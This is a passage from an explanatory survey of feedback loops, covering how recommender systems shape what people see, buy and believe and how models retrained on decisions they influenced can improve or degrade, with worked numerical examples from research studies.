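where *K* is the number of items and *p* is the chance of a special liking. In the hotel example the limit is about 0.87, so the difference of 0.1 is well within it. A constant share of people then go on making worse choices however much data the platform collects. In statistical terms, the estimates are inconsistent, because they do not approach the true values as data accumulates. The result also covers standard methods that deliberately try out uncertain items, as long as their scores settle on the average rating. It doesn't cover every pattern of taste, since the biases can happen to cancel out, but losses also grew steadily in simulations with three other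 patterns.

The same paper has a more hopeful result for a platform that could remove personal liking from the ratings. Much of the exploring would then come from the variety in people's tastes, because somebody would always have a reason to try a low-ranked item, and the total loss would grow only with the logarithm of the number of people. This helps less on a platform that shows a short selection, where someone who would like B may never see it.

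Good recommendations can also produce poor training data. Schmit and Riquelme simulated 2,000 people and 500 items, with a recommender based on matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each person and item with a short list of numbers and predicts how well the two match. When trained on ratings that people gave while following perfect recommendations, the recommender did barely better than no recommendations. It did best when trained on ratings of items assigned at random, which included many that people would never have chosen.

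### Recommendations mistaken for tastes

If a shop shows A to everyone and B to no one, its sales records suggest that people prefer A. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). It arises when a platform trains on behaviour that its own recommendations influenced but treats that behaviour as reflecting only people's tastes.

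The researchers simulated 100 people with fixed tastes, each of whom chose one item at every step while new items kept arriving. They compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one, which had exact data on how much each person would get out of each item. In some runs they trained the recommenders once, and in others they retrained them at every step. They measured how much the choices of similar people overlapped by dividing the number of items both people in a pair had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen.

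Some overlap is natural because similar people like similar things, so the overlap under the ideal recommender served as the benchmark. After a single round of training, overlap rose slightly above this benchmark and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, it kept growing under every recommender except the random one, but people did not benefit correspondingly more from their choices. Those who lost the most compared with the ideal tended to have the most excess overlap.

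Tastes never changed in this simulation, so people became more alike only in their behavior. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the order of a list affects choices. Chaney and colleagues assumed that people would choose the tenth item over the first only if it was more than six times as appealing. They based this on real click data and report that other assumptions gave similar results. But their simulated people knew, on average, 98% of what each item was worth to them, so most of their poor choices must have come from the order of the list.

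Confounding affects tests as well as training. A company that tests a new recommender on old records will favour designs similar to the recommender it was running when it collected those records. Researchers often use ratings from MovieLens, a film site that recommends what people with similar ratings liked. Chaney and colleagues expect methods of that type to look better on this data than they should.

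### When tastes move with exposure

People may also come to like what they see often. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, separate this effect, which they call an echo chamber, from a filter bubble, in which the system merely shows a narrow selection. They represent a person's interests at time *t* as a list of numbers μ_*t*, one for each item, and ask how far the list can move from its starting point μ_0. They define two kinds of degeneracy:

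- weak, if lim sup ‖μ_*t* − μ_0‖ = ∞, so that interests keep reaching new extremes but may come back in between
- strong, if lim ‖μ_*t* − μ_0‖ = ∞, so that interests move away for good

If the system never stops showing an item, weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising further and below which it always has some chance of falling further. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, the size of each step is limited and interest that is already extreme becomes more extreme, on average, by at least some fixed amount.

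The extra condition rules out boredom. If someone tires of cooking videos after watching 20 of them, their interest drifts back towards normal. Jiang and colleagues include such a case, in which the next level of interest is (1 + *k*) times the current level plus a constant. Interest settles whenever *k* is between −2 and 0. In their account, whether interest runs away depends on the person, though a recommender can speed up or slow down a runaway interest.

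One simulation modeled a person who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking on an item raised the person's interest in it by a small amount, and not clicking lowered it by the same amount. Every recommender except a random one soon narrowed its selection to the five items that clicks reinforced most. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the person's current interests made those interests drift faster than two standard learning methods did. Random recommendations also caused drift, though slowly, because repeated exposure is enough to change interests in this model.

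Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, apply a similar idea to news. A person has an opinion *o* on one issue, between −1 and 1. A news site recommends articles that are either for (*p* = 1) or against (*p* = −1). After each article, the opinion becomes

*o*(*t* + 1) = α*o*(0) + β*o*(*t*) + γ*p*(*t*).

The three weights add up to 1. α is the pull of the person's original opinion, β is the pull of the current one, and γ is the influence of the new article. The chance that the person clicks on the article is

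½ + ½*o*(*t*)*p*(*t*).

Someone with an opinion of 0.3 clicks on 65% of the articles in favour and 35% of those against. The site counts the clicks and usually shows the side with the higher click rate, but shows the other side a small share ε of the time. If one side stays ahead, the opinion settles on average at

(α*o*(0) ± γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ),

with a plus sign if the articles in favour are ahead and a minus sign if those against are.

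One of their simulations uses α = 0.15, β = 0.7, γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05. A person who starts at 0.3 ends up near 0.6 or near −0.3, depending on which side's articles the site settles on. If the site chose sides at random, the same person would average about 0.15. As with the two items, a little early luck can decide the outcome, and the site can get stuck with the side that gets fewer clicks. It would get clicks on about 77% of its recommendations if it settled on articles in favour and about 64% if it settled on articles against. But here the site's estimates end up correct, because a person at −0.3 really does prefer articles against.

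Most opinions in the simulations ended up more extreme than they began. The equations make this fairly easy, since every headline shifts the reader's opinion, even if the reader doesn't click on it. Rossi and colleagues argue that the bias would be stronger if only the articles people read had an influence. But they chose the weights themselves. If γ were much smaller than α, the recommendations would hardly matter.

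### Preference amplification at Facebook

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Facebook and Harvard extended this work to matrix factorisation in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021). In matrix factorisation, a response to one item also changes the predictions for similar ones. The system represents each person and each item as a list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score *s*. The predicted probability that the person will like the item is σ(*s*), where σ is the same curve that turns reward-model scores into probabilities, so a positive score means a chance above 50%. The system shows items with higher scores more often.

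The key assumption is that people's actual tastes run slightly ahead of the predictions:

actual chance − predicted chance = *g* × *c* × *r*(*s*), where *r*(*s*) ≈ 2.33*s* exp(−*s*²).

Here *g* is how easily the person is influenced, and *c* keeps the actual chance between 0 and 1. Because *r*(*s*) has the same sign as *s*, the person likes high-scoring items a little more than predicted and low-scoring items a little less. The gap fades for very high or very low scores, on the assumption that people with firm views change little. Each training update moves the prediction towards the person's actual taste, which pushes the scores further from zero, and the person's taste then becomes more extreme than the new prediction.

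Amplification occurs if the items vary in every dimension the system uses to describe them and the system starts with some estimate of the person's preferences, however faint. The magnitude of the person's list of numbers, which measures how strong the recorded preferences are, then grows with every expected update. The list is expected to stay the same only if it records no preferences at all. If the item features are also uncorrelated and on the same scale, every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign, so likes and dislikes both become stronger.

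The proof assumes, but does not show, that people always run ahead of the predictions. If *g* were zero, the predictions could become accurate and stay accurate. Kalimeris and colleagues also leave open how fast the amplification happens. In their simulations, a person who initially leaned towards a rare kind of problematic content got more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of all items, because ordinary items that resembled it led the recommendations towards it.

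The team also ran a live test on Facebook's video recommendations. Facebook allows videos with borderline nudity, and the team picked users for whom these had averaged more than a quarter of what they saw over a week. The team cut these videos' scores to a tenth for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

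This suggests that the system had been showing these people more borderline content than was good even for engagement. The result is weak evidence that their tastes had changed, because the team didn't measure tastes and a system that overreacted to a few clicks made out of curiosity could have produced the same result. None of these recommenders was designed to change people's preferences. A later section covers systems that gain reward by doing so.

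### Broader baskets in a narrower market

A recommender can broaden what each person buys while narrowing what people buy overall. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, which used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two years of purchases across 1,561 product categories. They retrained each recommender every month. The simulated customers made a fixed share of their choices from a list of 20 recommendations and the rest by a rule based on what they and others had bought before.

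The researchers measured how concentrated purchases were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across products and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on very few. When customers relied entirely on recommendations, the average coefficient for individuals was 11% to 35% lower than when they ignored recommendations, depending on the recommender. But with most recommenders, total sales across all customers became more concentrated.

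An invented example shows how both can happen. Ten shoppers each buy ten products a month, mostly a personal favourite that none of the others buy. Recommendations then lead all of them to buy more coffee and vitamins:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each shopper's purchases | 8 favourites, 1 coffee, 1 vitamins | 4 favourites, 3 coffee, 3 vitamins |
| Gini coefficient for each shopper | 0.47 | 0.07 |
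| Coffee and vitamins as a share of all sales | 20% | 60% |
| Gini coefficient for all sales | 0.03 | 0.43 |

Each basket is more balanced, but the baskets now resemble one another and the ten favourites have lost half their sales. No shopper has tried anything new. The individual coefficient covers only the products a person already buys, so it can fall without the person trying anything new.

Concentration is common in these simulations but not inevitable. In the Amazon simulation, the outcome depended heavily on the algorithm. When customers relied fully on the LightGCN recommender, it suggested only the 20 most popular categories, and the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled. The NeuMF recommender, which made the most accurate predictions, left total sales about as concentrated as they were without recommendations and reduced the overlap by a third.

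In the 2026 follow-up, Barlacchi and colleagues added listening histories from the music site Last.fm. After two simulated years, greater reliance on recommendations was again associated with more balanced individual consumption, clearly for music but only slightly for Amazon. But when they followed people over time, individual consumption became less balanced at every level of reliance. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

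That conclusion seems too strong, because the two comparisons measure different things. Comparing people who rely on recommendations with people who don't, after the same amount of time, isolates the effect of the recommendations, which was often to broaden consumption. Following one group over time also picks up everything else that changes. At the study's lowest level of reliance, nobody follows a recommendation, so narrowing in that group has to come from the rule for unaided choices, which draws 80% of its options from things that the person or other people have already consumed often.

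### What simulations cannot show

Krauth (2022) explains in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* why researchers often use simulations. Experiments on a large platform can require several engineering teams and may cost the company revenue, and outsiders rarely get access to the data. Even insiders can measure qualities such as happiness only indirectly, through clicks and ratings. In a simulation, researchers know every user's true tastes and can rerun the same scenario with a single change.

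A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but not how strong it is in real life, because researchers choose how quickly tastes change, how much a high ranking matters and whether people get bored. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated shoppers ignore prices and have no brand loyalty or desire for novelty. Smaller decisions matter too. Their two papers used the same Amazon dataset with different customers and partly different recommenders, and the effect on individual purchases was substantial in one and mild in the other.

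Users' choices can also narrow for different reasons. Tastes stayed fixed in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues and changed in the one by Jiang and colleagues, but in both, users ended up with a narrower range of items than suited their original tastes. A platform's operators therefore can't tell from narrowing choices alone whether users' tastes have changed or only the items they are shown have.

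### Purchases and listening on real platforms

Field experiments on diversity have produced conflicting results. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar randomly varied recommendations at an online retailer. Recommendations based on other customers' behaviour led each customer to buy a wider range of products but made total sales more concentrated, much as in the Amazon simulation. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz and colleagues (2020) found the reverse for podcasts on Spotify, where personalised recommendations made each listener's podcasts about 12% less diverse but raised diversity across all listeners by about 6%. This may be because the retailer's method steered different people towards the same popular products, while Spotify's steered them towards different niches.

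Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, examined years of records from MovieLens. The films recommended to users became slightly less varied over time, but the narrowing was weaker for users who followed the recommendations. Similarly, in the 2026 simulation, consumption narrowed over time, but relying on recommendations often went with more variety. The MovieLens users chose whether to follow the recommendations, so those who did may have had broader tastes to begin with.

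### Opinions on real platforms

Ranking clearly changes what people see, but the evidence that it changes their opinions is much weaker. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) found that Facebook users' own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to limit their contact with opposing views in political news. Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change.

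In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people feel somewhat less hostile to the opposing party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. Facebook's algorithm was also less likely to show people posts from outlets on the other side, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. This is another example of the exposure problem, because people can't click on posts they aren't shown.

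Audits record what a system offers rather than how people react. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) followed chains of recommendations and found routes to more extreme channels. They collected the recommendations without personalisation, so the audit shows that the routes existed but not how many viewers took them.

The simulations cover longer periods than the experiments that found small effects, and often start with people whom no recommender has influenced, so the experiments don't refute them. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, give one reason why short studies could miss an effect. They simulated 500 social media users who moved towards opinions close to their own, ignored distant ones, and sometimes unfollowed an account they disagreed with and followed a recommended one instead. When the system recommended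 posts that matched a user's opinion, the network split into like-minded groups before opinions moved far apart, so an early survey of opinions would have found little polarisation. Polarisation came later than with recommendations based on shared connections, but ended up stronger. However, the rule that users ignore distant opinions makes some clustering likely from the start, so the simulation is better evidence about the order of these changes than about their size.

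An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect on opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some current issues, but their party loyalty and hostility to the other side did not change. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithmic feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. This could also help explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where users who lost the algorithm kept the accounts they had started following while it was on.

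## What happens when a model is retrained on decisions it influenced

A company that retrains its model every year on the latest decisions is partly training it on decisions that last year's model influenced. Over several rounds, the model can get steadily better or steadily worse, and the company may be unable to tell which. The direction depends largely on how often people catch the model's errors and how often they overturn its correct answers.

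### Predictions that change outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard theory. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Most machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model in use. They write D(θ) for the data that appear when people act on a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that the old one produced:

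new θ = the parameters with the lowest average error on data from D(old θ).

A system reaches a stable point when further retraining no longer changes its performance. In this theory, a stable point is a model that fits the data it influenced at least as well as any other model would, so retraining produces the same model.

Suppose 8% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's lowest interest rate. For each percentage point of risk it predicts, the bank charges more interest, which adds 0.2 points to the default rate. If the bank first predicts that 5% will default, 9% do. A model retrained on that result predicts 9%, and 9.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 10%, which matches the actual default rate.

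A stable prediction need not have the lowest error, even by the bank's own measure. If the bank predicted 0% and charged its lowest rate, only 8% would default, and the average squared error would be 0.080 instead of 0.090. But retraining on those outcomes would raise the prediction. The model with the lowest error can also be more extreme than the stable one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias grows with the prediction. The lowest-error model exaggerates the bias because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

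### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. The condition is that

ρ = *L* × β / γ

is below 1. *L* is how far the data shift when the model changes, β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error measure, and γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by ρ or less. In the loan example the factor is 0.2, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1, then to 0.2.

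Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that the data often respond abruptly instead. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at or above a threshold, a tiny change in the score can change the treatment and therefore the outcome. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and 60% of a certain group deteriorate without treatment but 20% with it. If a model predicts 60% for this group, they are all treated and 20% deteriorate. The next model, trained on those outcomes, predicts 20%, so none of them are treated and 60% deteriorate. Retraining alternates between the two predictions indefinitely.

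A company can avoid the swing by choosing at random between several models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that standard methods of gradual updating lead to a stable mixture of this kind, no matter how the predictions affect the data. Farina and Perdomo then found a method that needs far fewer model releases. The number of releases grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and only slowly with the precision required. This matters because, as they note, a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. However, their guarantee assumes a convex error measure, and the method is far from practical for models with billions of parameters.

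Stability also guarantees little about how patients fare. In the example above, the hospital could use a model that predicts 50% a quarter of the time and one that predicts just under 50% the rest of the time. A quarter of the patients would be treated and half of all patients would deteriorate, so no single prediction would fit the combined data noticeably better than 50%. If the hospital treated everyone, only 20% would deteriorate.

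### When the truth stays fixed but the labels move

A model's mark on a scan can change the diagnosis a clinician records, though not whether the patient has a tumour, and the next model learns from that record. Sühr and colleagues adapted performative prediction to this situation, in which the ground truth stays the same while the labels move towards or away from it.

Let *U* be the quality of a model's answers, measured against the ground truth. The central object is what Sühr and colleagues call the collaborative characteristic function, which gives the average quality of people's decisions when a model of quality *U* assists them:

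Δ(*U*) = *U* + δ.

The term δ is how much people improve the model's answers, and it is negative if people make the answers worse. Sühr and colleagues assume that the company collects enough data for the next model to reproduce people's decisions perfectly. The next model's quality is therefore Δ(*U*), the following model's is Δ(Δ(*U*)), and so on.

The loop can be drawn as a graph, with a curve showing the quality of assisted decisions (vertical axis) for each level of model quality (horizontal axis). A 45-degree line marks where the two are equal. Each round of retraining is traced by going up from the current model's quality to the curve, then sideways to the 45-degree line, which gives the next model's quality. Each model is better than the last where the curve lies above the line and worse where it lies below. The stable points are where the curve meets the line.

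If people never make a model's answers worse, quality never falls from one round to the next, and if they never improve the answers, it never rises. In both cases, quality eventually reaches a stable point. Quality has an upper and a lower limit, and Sühr and colleagues assume that each change has a minimum size, so it can change only a finite number of times.

A real curve may cross the line several times. If clinicians improve on tools that are 70% to 90% accurate but do worse than the tool outside that range, a company that starts with a 72% accurate tool will see its accuracy rise towards 90% with retraining, while one that starts at 68% will see it fall. Without ground truth, neither company can tell where on the line its tool has stopped.

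A single curve is a simplification because two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, and people may spot one model's mistakes more easily than the other's.

### The knapsack experiment

To estimate such a curve, Sühr and colleagues needed a task that is hard for people but has a known best answer, so they chose the knapsack problem. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to pack the most valuable selection under a weight limit. In the study, 1,408 participants from the United Kingdom solved ten problems each. The researchers excluded 119 from the analysis because they had reloaded the page or used the back button.

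Some participants saw a recommended selection from one of six models, which achieved between 72% and 92% of the maximum value on average. People without recommendations reached 90.9%. Those with the weakest model reached 89.4%, far above the model's own 72% and not clearly different from working alone. Those with the strongest model reached 92.6%, about half a point above the model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate a stable point at around 92%. If people's results rose in a straight line with the model's between these two cases, a company that started with the weakest model would reach that point in about two rounds of retraining.

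That estimate is at the edge of the range they tested, so the data don't establish whether people would improve on a model that achieved 96% or do worse than it. When Sühr and colleagues instead counted how often people found the best possible packing, they saw no stable point in the range, because people still improved on every model.

Participants also sometimes rejected recommendations that were better than their own selections, even though the screen showed the value of both. With better models, they followed the recommendation more often, but when they didn't, their own answer was more likely to be worse than the recommended one. Always submitting the higher-valued option would have raised the whole curve and the stable point with it.

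Offering a bonus made no difference to performance. Participants without a bonus reached 89.7%, while those who could earn 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70% reached between 88.6% and 90.0%. But Sühr and colleagues varied the bonus only among people who had no recommendations, so the result doesn't show whether payment would make people check a machine's answers more carefully.

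The researchers also did not retrain any models. To save money, they trained all six on optimal solutions rather than on participants' answers, then inferred what a sequence of models would do. Models trained on human answers could make mistakes that people find harder to notice, because people make the same ones. Participants could also see the score of their knapsack solution, but a clinician who overrides a mark gets no such number, so the curve for medical scans could be much less favourable.

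### The scan tool over several rounds

The scan tool from earlier sections makes a simple illustration, with invented figures. Let *m* be the tool's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *w* the false override rate. There are only two marks, so rejecting a wrong one always produces a correct label. The stored labels are correct when clinicians accept a correct mark or catch a wrong one. If the next model is exactly as accurate as its labels, its accuracy is

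*m*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *m*)*c*.

Accuracy stops changing when the correct marks that clinicians spoil balance the wrong ones they catch, so that *mw* = (1 − *m*)*c*. This gives a stable point at

*c* / (*c* + *w*).

Long-run accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two rates, not on the starting accuracy. Each round removes a share *c* + *w* of the remaining distance to that long-run level.

Suppose the first tool is right on 80% of scans and clinicians wrongly override 3% of its correct marks. If they catch 15% of its errors, the next model is right on 80.6%, and accuracy rises towards 83.3% with repeated retraining. If they catch only 5%, the next model is right on 78.6%, and accuracy falls towards 62.5%.

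| Rounds of retraining | Accuracy (catch rate 15%) | Acceptance rate (catch rate 15%) | Accuracy (catch rate 5%) | Acceptance rate (catch rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 80.6% | 94.7% | 78.6% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 94.9% | 74.0% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 94.9% | 70.1% | 96.4% |
| Limit | 83.3% | 95.0% | 62.5% | 96.3% |

A manager who compared the two hospitals by acceptance rate would prefer the one whose tool is getting worse. Likewise, if clinicians in the first hospital became less attentive and their catch rate fell from 15% to 5%, the acceptance rate would rise by two points just as the tool began to decline. Errors would then nearly double, from 20% of scans to 37.5%, while acceptance would fall by only about a third of a percentage point.

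When the tool is 80% accurate, clinicians must catch more than 12% of its errors for retraining on their decisions to improve the next model. The same inequality determines whether overriding reduces errors at all, so clinicians whose overrides make the tool's answers worse today also make its successor worse.

If clinicians ignored the marks and were right 85% of the time on their own, they would correct 85% of the wrong marks and replace 15% of the correct ones with errors. The next model would be 85% accurate after a single round, regardless of how accurate the first one was. A tool that people rely on heavily changes more slowly, because most of its labels are copies of its own output.

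This calculation holds both rates constant, but in practice they would probably change. People may check less as they get used to a tool, and as the tool improves, its remaining errors may become harder to spot.

### When a new model does not copy every error

The table depends on each model reproducing the error rate in its labels, but many learning methods don't do this. If the tool wrongly marks 1,000 similar scans as "normal" and clinicians correct 150 of them, the stored labels are 850 "normal" and 150 "abnormal". A model that takes the majority label for each kind of scan will mark all 1,000 "normal" again, despite the 150 corrections.

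With such a learner, the tool keeps its errors whenever clinicians catch fewer than half of them. It also keeps its correct answers, because the 3% that clinicians wrongly override never form a majority. The tool would stay at 80% accuracy in both hospitals.

The average catch rate can then be misleading. For example, clinicians might catch 60% of the errors on some kinds of scan and 5% on the rest, for an average of 15%. The first retraining fixes every error on the scans where clinicians catch 60%, and accuracy rises to about 83.6%. Accuracy then stops improving, because clinicians almost always miss the errors that remain.

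Real models fall somewhere between these cases. They can become more accurate than their labels by averaging out scattered mistakes, or less accurate by learning too little from the labels. Sühr and colleagues represent this as a tilt in the 45-degree line. Successive models may get worse even when people improve on each one, if too little of the improvement carries over to the next. Consistent errors are the hardest for any learner to remove, and a model's own errors tend to be consistent because it gives similar answers to similar cases.

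A model's accuracy can still change when no human reviews its decisions. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) analysed a college that trains its admissions model mostly on labels from last year's model. Applicants adapt to last year's model and become slightly better qualified, but the model labels everyone it admits as qualified, including some who are not. The share of applicants labelled "qualified" in the training data therefore grows, and each new model is more generous.

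Xie and Zhang proved that, under their assumptions, the share of applicants admitted rises every year. The share of applicants who are qualified can fall at the same time, because a lower bar gives people less reason to improve. In experiments with one human label for every 20 from the model, the college tended towards admitting everyone. Their most important assumption is that nobody checks how admitted students turn out.

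### How suggestions change people's labels

Studies of people who label data with the help of a machine's suggestions provide some real catch rates for the calculations. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians, most of them senior medical students, to find each medical term in hospital notes and match it to one of more than 400,000 concepts. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or mental status.

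In the first stage, the clinicians chose the terms themselves, and some of them then saw a list of ten possible labels. When the right label was missing because the term was difficult for the software, clinicians with a list searched further more than 80% of the time and did about as well as those without one. They did worse when the researchers secretly removed a right label that clinicians could reasonably expect to see, finding the correct term and label 53% of the time, compared with 76% for those without a list. The clinicians had learned where the software was weak, but this knowledge didn't help when the software made an unusual mistake.

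In the second stage, the software filled in many annotations in advance. Clinicians kept over 99% of the fully correct ones. The median clinician left 17% of wrong labels unchanged, though individuals ranged from 8% to 58%. Their first-stage performance did not predict who would accept more. Some clinicians' notes included suggestions that highlighted text that should not have been labeled at all, and these clinicians kept 33% of those suggestions on average.

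These catch rates are far above the 5% and 15% in the scan example. If clinicians always choose the right replacement, a catch rate of 83% and a false override rate of 1% give a stable point of almost 99% under the formula. Retraining on these labels would therefore probably improve the software on the terms it had marked.

The terms the model had missed are a bigger concern. Clinicians with suggestions annotated a median of 58% of them, compared with 74% for those without. Only three people worked without suggestions, but changes from the first stage point in the same direction. Clinicians who received suggestions found 12% fewer such terms than before, while the others found 4% more. Yet in the exit survey, everyone who had received suggestions said the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to find.

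A model trained on these notes would treat each missing annotation as evidence that there was nothing to annotate. The catch rate doesn't measure this loss, because it covers only the software's suggestions.

### Evidence of little bias

Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, cite several other annotation studies that used expert annotators and found no measurable bias from suggested labels. Their own experiment tested students without special training and is one of the few to include retraining.

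The 21 students labelled tweets about pandemic measures as unrelated, neutral, supportive or critical. Seven saw no suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The last seven started with the same model, but in the second round the software retrained a separate copy for each student on that student's own labels, ten tweets at a time.

Students' acceptance rate barely changed over time, going from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the retrained ones, which suggests that they did not come to trust the suggestions more. One student, however, accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, and the student whose model had changed least accepted the most.

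Students with suggestions also gave more accurate answers. On 60 test tweets, accuracy was 71% without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with retraining. This comparison favors the suggestions, which matched the experts' answers on at least 94% of these tweets, probably because the tweets came from the model's training set. A fairer test is to use the students' labels on new tweets to train other models. On the experts' tweets, models trained on labels from the assisted groups did at least as well as models trained on unassisted labels, so a good first model can pass on some of what it learned from experts.

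The evidence against a harmful loop is weaker than the evidence for a helpful start. The acceptance rate can hold steady while the catch rate falls, as the scan example shows, and the new tweets had no expert answers for comparison. The retraining covered only 70 tweets per student. The researchers also removed one student in the retrained group who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. This makes sense for a study of attentive annotators, but a company that collects clicks automatically may keep such labels.

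### Ratings that follow the prediction

Tastes are harder to study, because only the person who watched a film can report how much they liked it. Researchers can still randomly vary the predicted rating they show someone and see whether the person's own rating changes. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review their experiments of this kind with films, television programmes, songs and jokes in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022). Raising or lowering the displayed prediction by one star moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction.

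The effect appeared even when people rated something they had just watched or heard, so faded memory can't fully explain it. Raising a song's predicted rating by one star also increased what people would pay for it by almost 20%, even though they had already listened to a sample.

Suppose a person would give a film three stars without seeing a prediction, but a recommendation site predicts four. After seeing that prediction, the person gives 3.35. The site records an error of 0.65 stars when the real error is 1, so showing the prediction has hidden about a third of the error. If the site then predicted 3.35 for a similar viewer, that person would give about 3.12. In this simple case the error shrinks with each round, much as the prediction settled in the loan example. The main harm is that the site looks more accurate than it is and learns more slowly.

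If a site or a seller kept raising certain predictions, users' ratings would keep rising with them. Adomavicius and colleagues warn that this bias leaves recommenders open to manipulation.

The bias seems to come from seeing the predicted rating. All seven ways of displaying predicted ratings that were tested produced the bias, though graphical displays reduced it. When people saw a list of recommended items without predicted ratings, their later ratings showed no detectable bias. Such a list still influences which films people watch, and therefore which ratings the site collects, but people seem to judge those films for themselves.

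### A benefit that depends on the answer key

Each of these studies compares people's answers with a standard, and the choice of standard can change the result. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested this with 51 Hungarian secondary-school students who had no medical training. The students looked at 50 knee X-rays for signs of osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI's help, at least four weeks apart. The X-rays came from the same public collection as the labels the AI had learned from.

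Measured against the collection's labels, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help, a statistically significant difference. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images independently. They placed 23 of the 50 images in a borderline grade, neither healthy nor diseased. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis but was in a simpler test.

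Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 borderline images, where seeing the AI's answer raised agreement with the collection's labels by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points on the rest. On these images, the students may have learned little about knees from the AI and instead moved towards the labelling habits of the collection used to train it. When the researchers counted every borderline image as healthy, or every one as diseased, the benefit was again not significant.

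The panel was also an imperfect standard. Its members often disagreed before they discussed the images, and they tended to give higher grades than the collection's. With so few images left, the second analysis could also have missed a modest benefit. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the result changed with the standard, not that the panel was right.

When a company retrains its model, the training and test labels may come from the same assisted decisions. If using the model has made clinicians' decisions more like its recommendations, the retrained model will match those decisions more closely and score higher without diagnosing patients any better. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) similarly found that the quality of labels made with a language model's help affected both how well models appeared to perform and what a model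 learned from them. The training experiment used only one, fairly small model.

### Clinical models after deployment

Evidence from real hospitals is scarce. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* reported that nobody had yet observed this kind of feedback loop in healthcare, although researchers had noted such loops in predictive policing. The evidence has grown slowly partly because regulation keeps most medical AI locked after approval.

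*MLHOps* (2023), a review of how hospitals run machine learning systems, cites improved diagnosis of collapsed lungs after retraining, but warns that updates can reduce accuracy and introduce bias. These results don't establish what happens when a model trains on decisions it influenced. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that researchers developed and tested the usual updating methods mainly on research databases, where no earlier version of the model had affected the patients' care.

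Scotland's health service uses a tool called SPARRA to predict which patients will need emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version, which the team developed while family doctors could already see the third version's scores. If doctors acted on high scores and prevented some admissions, the new version could learn to give similar patients lower scores, and doctors may then stop helping them. The team identifies this as a potential effect but does not show that it happened.

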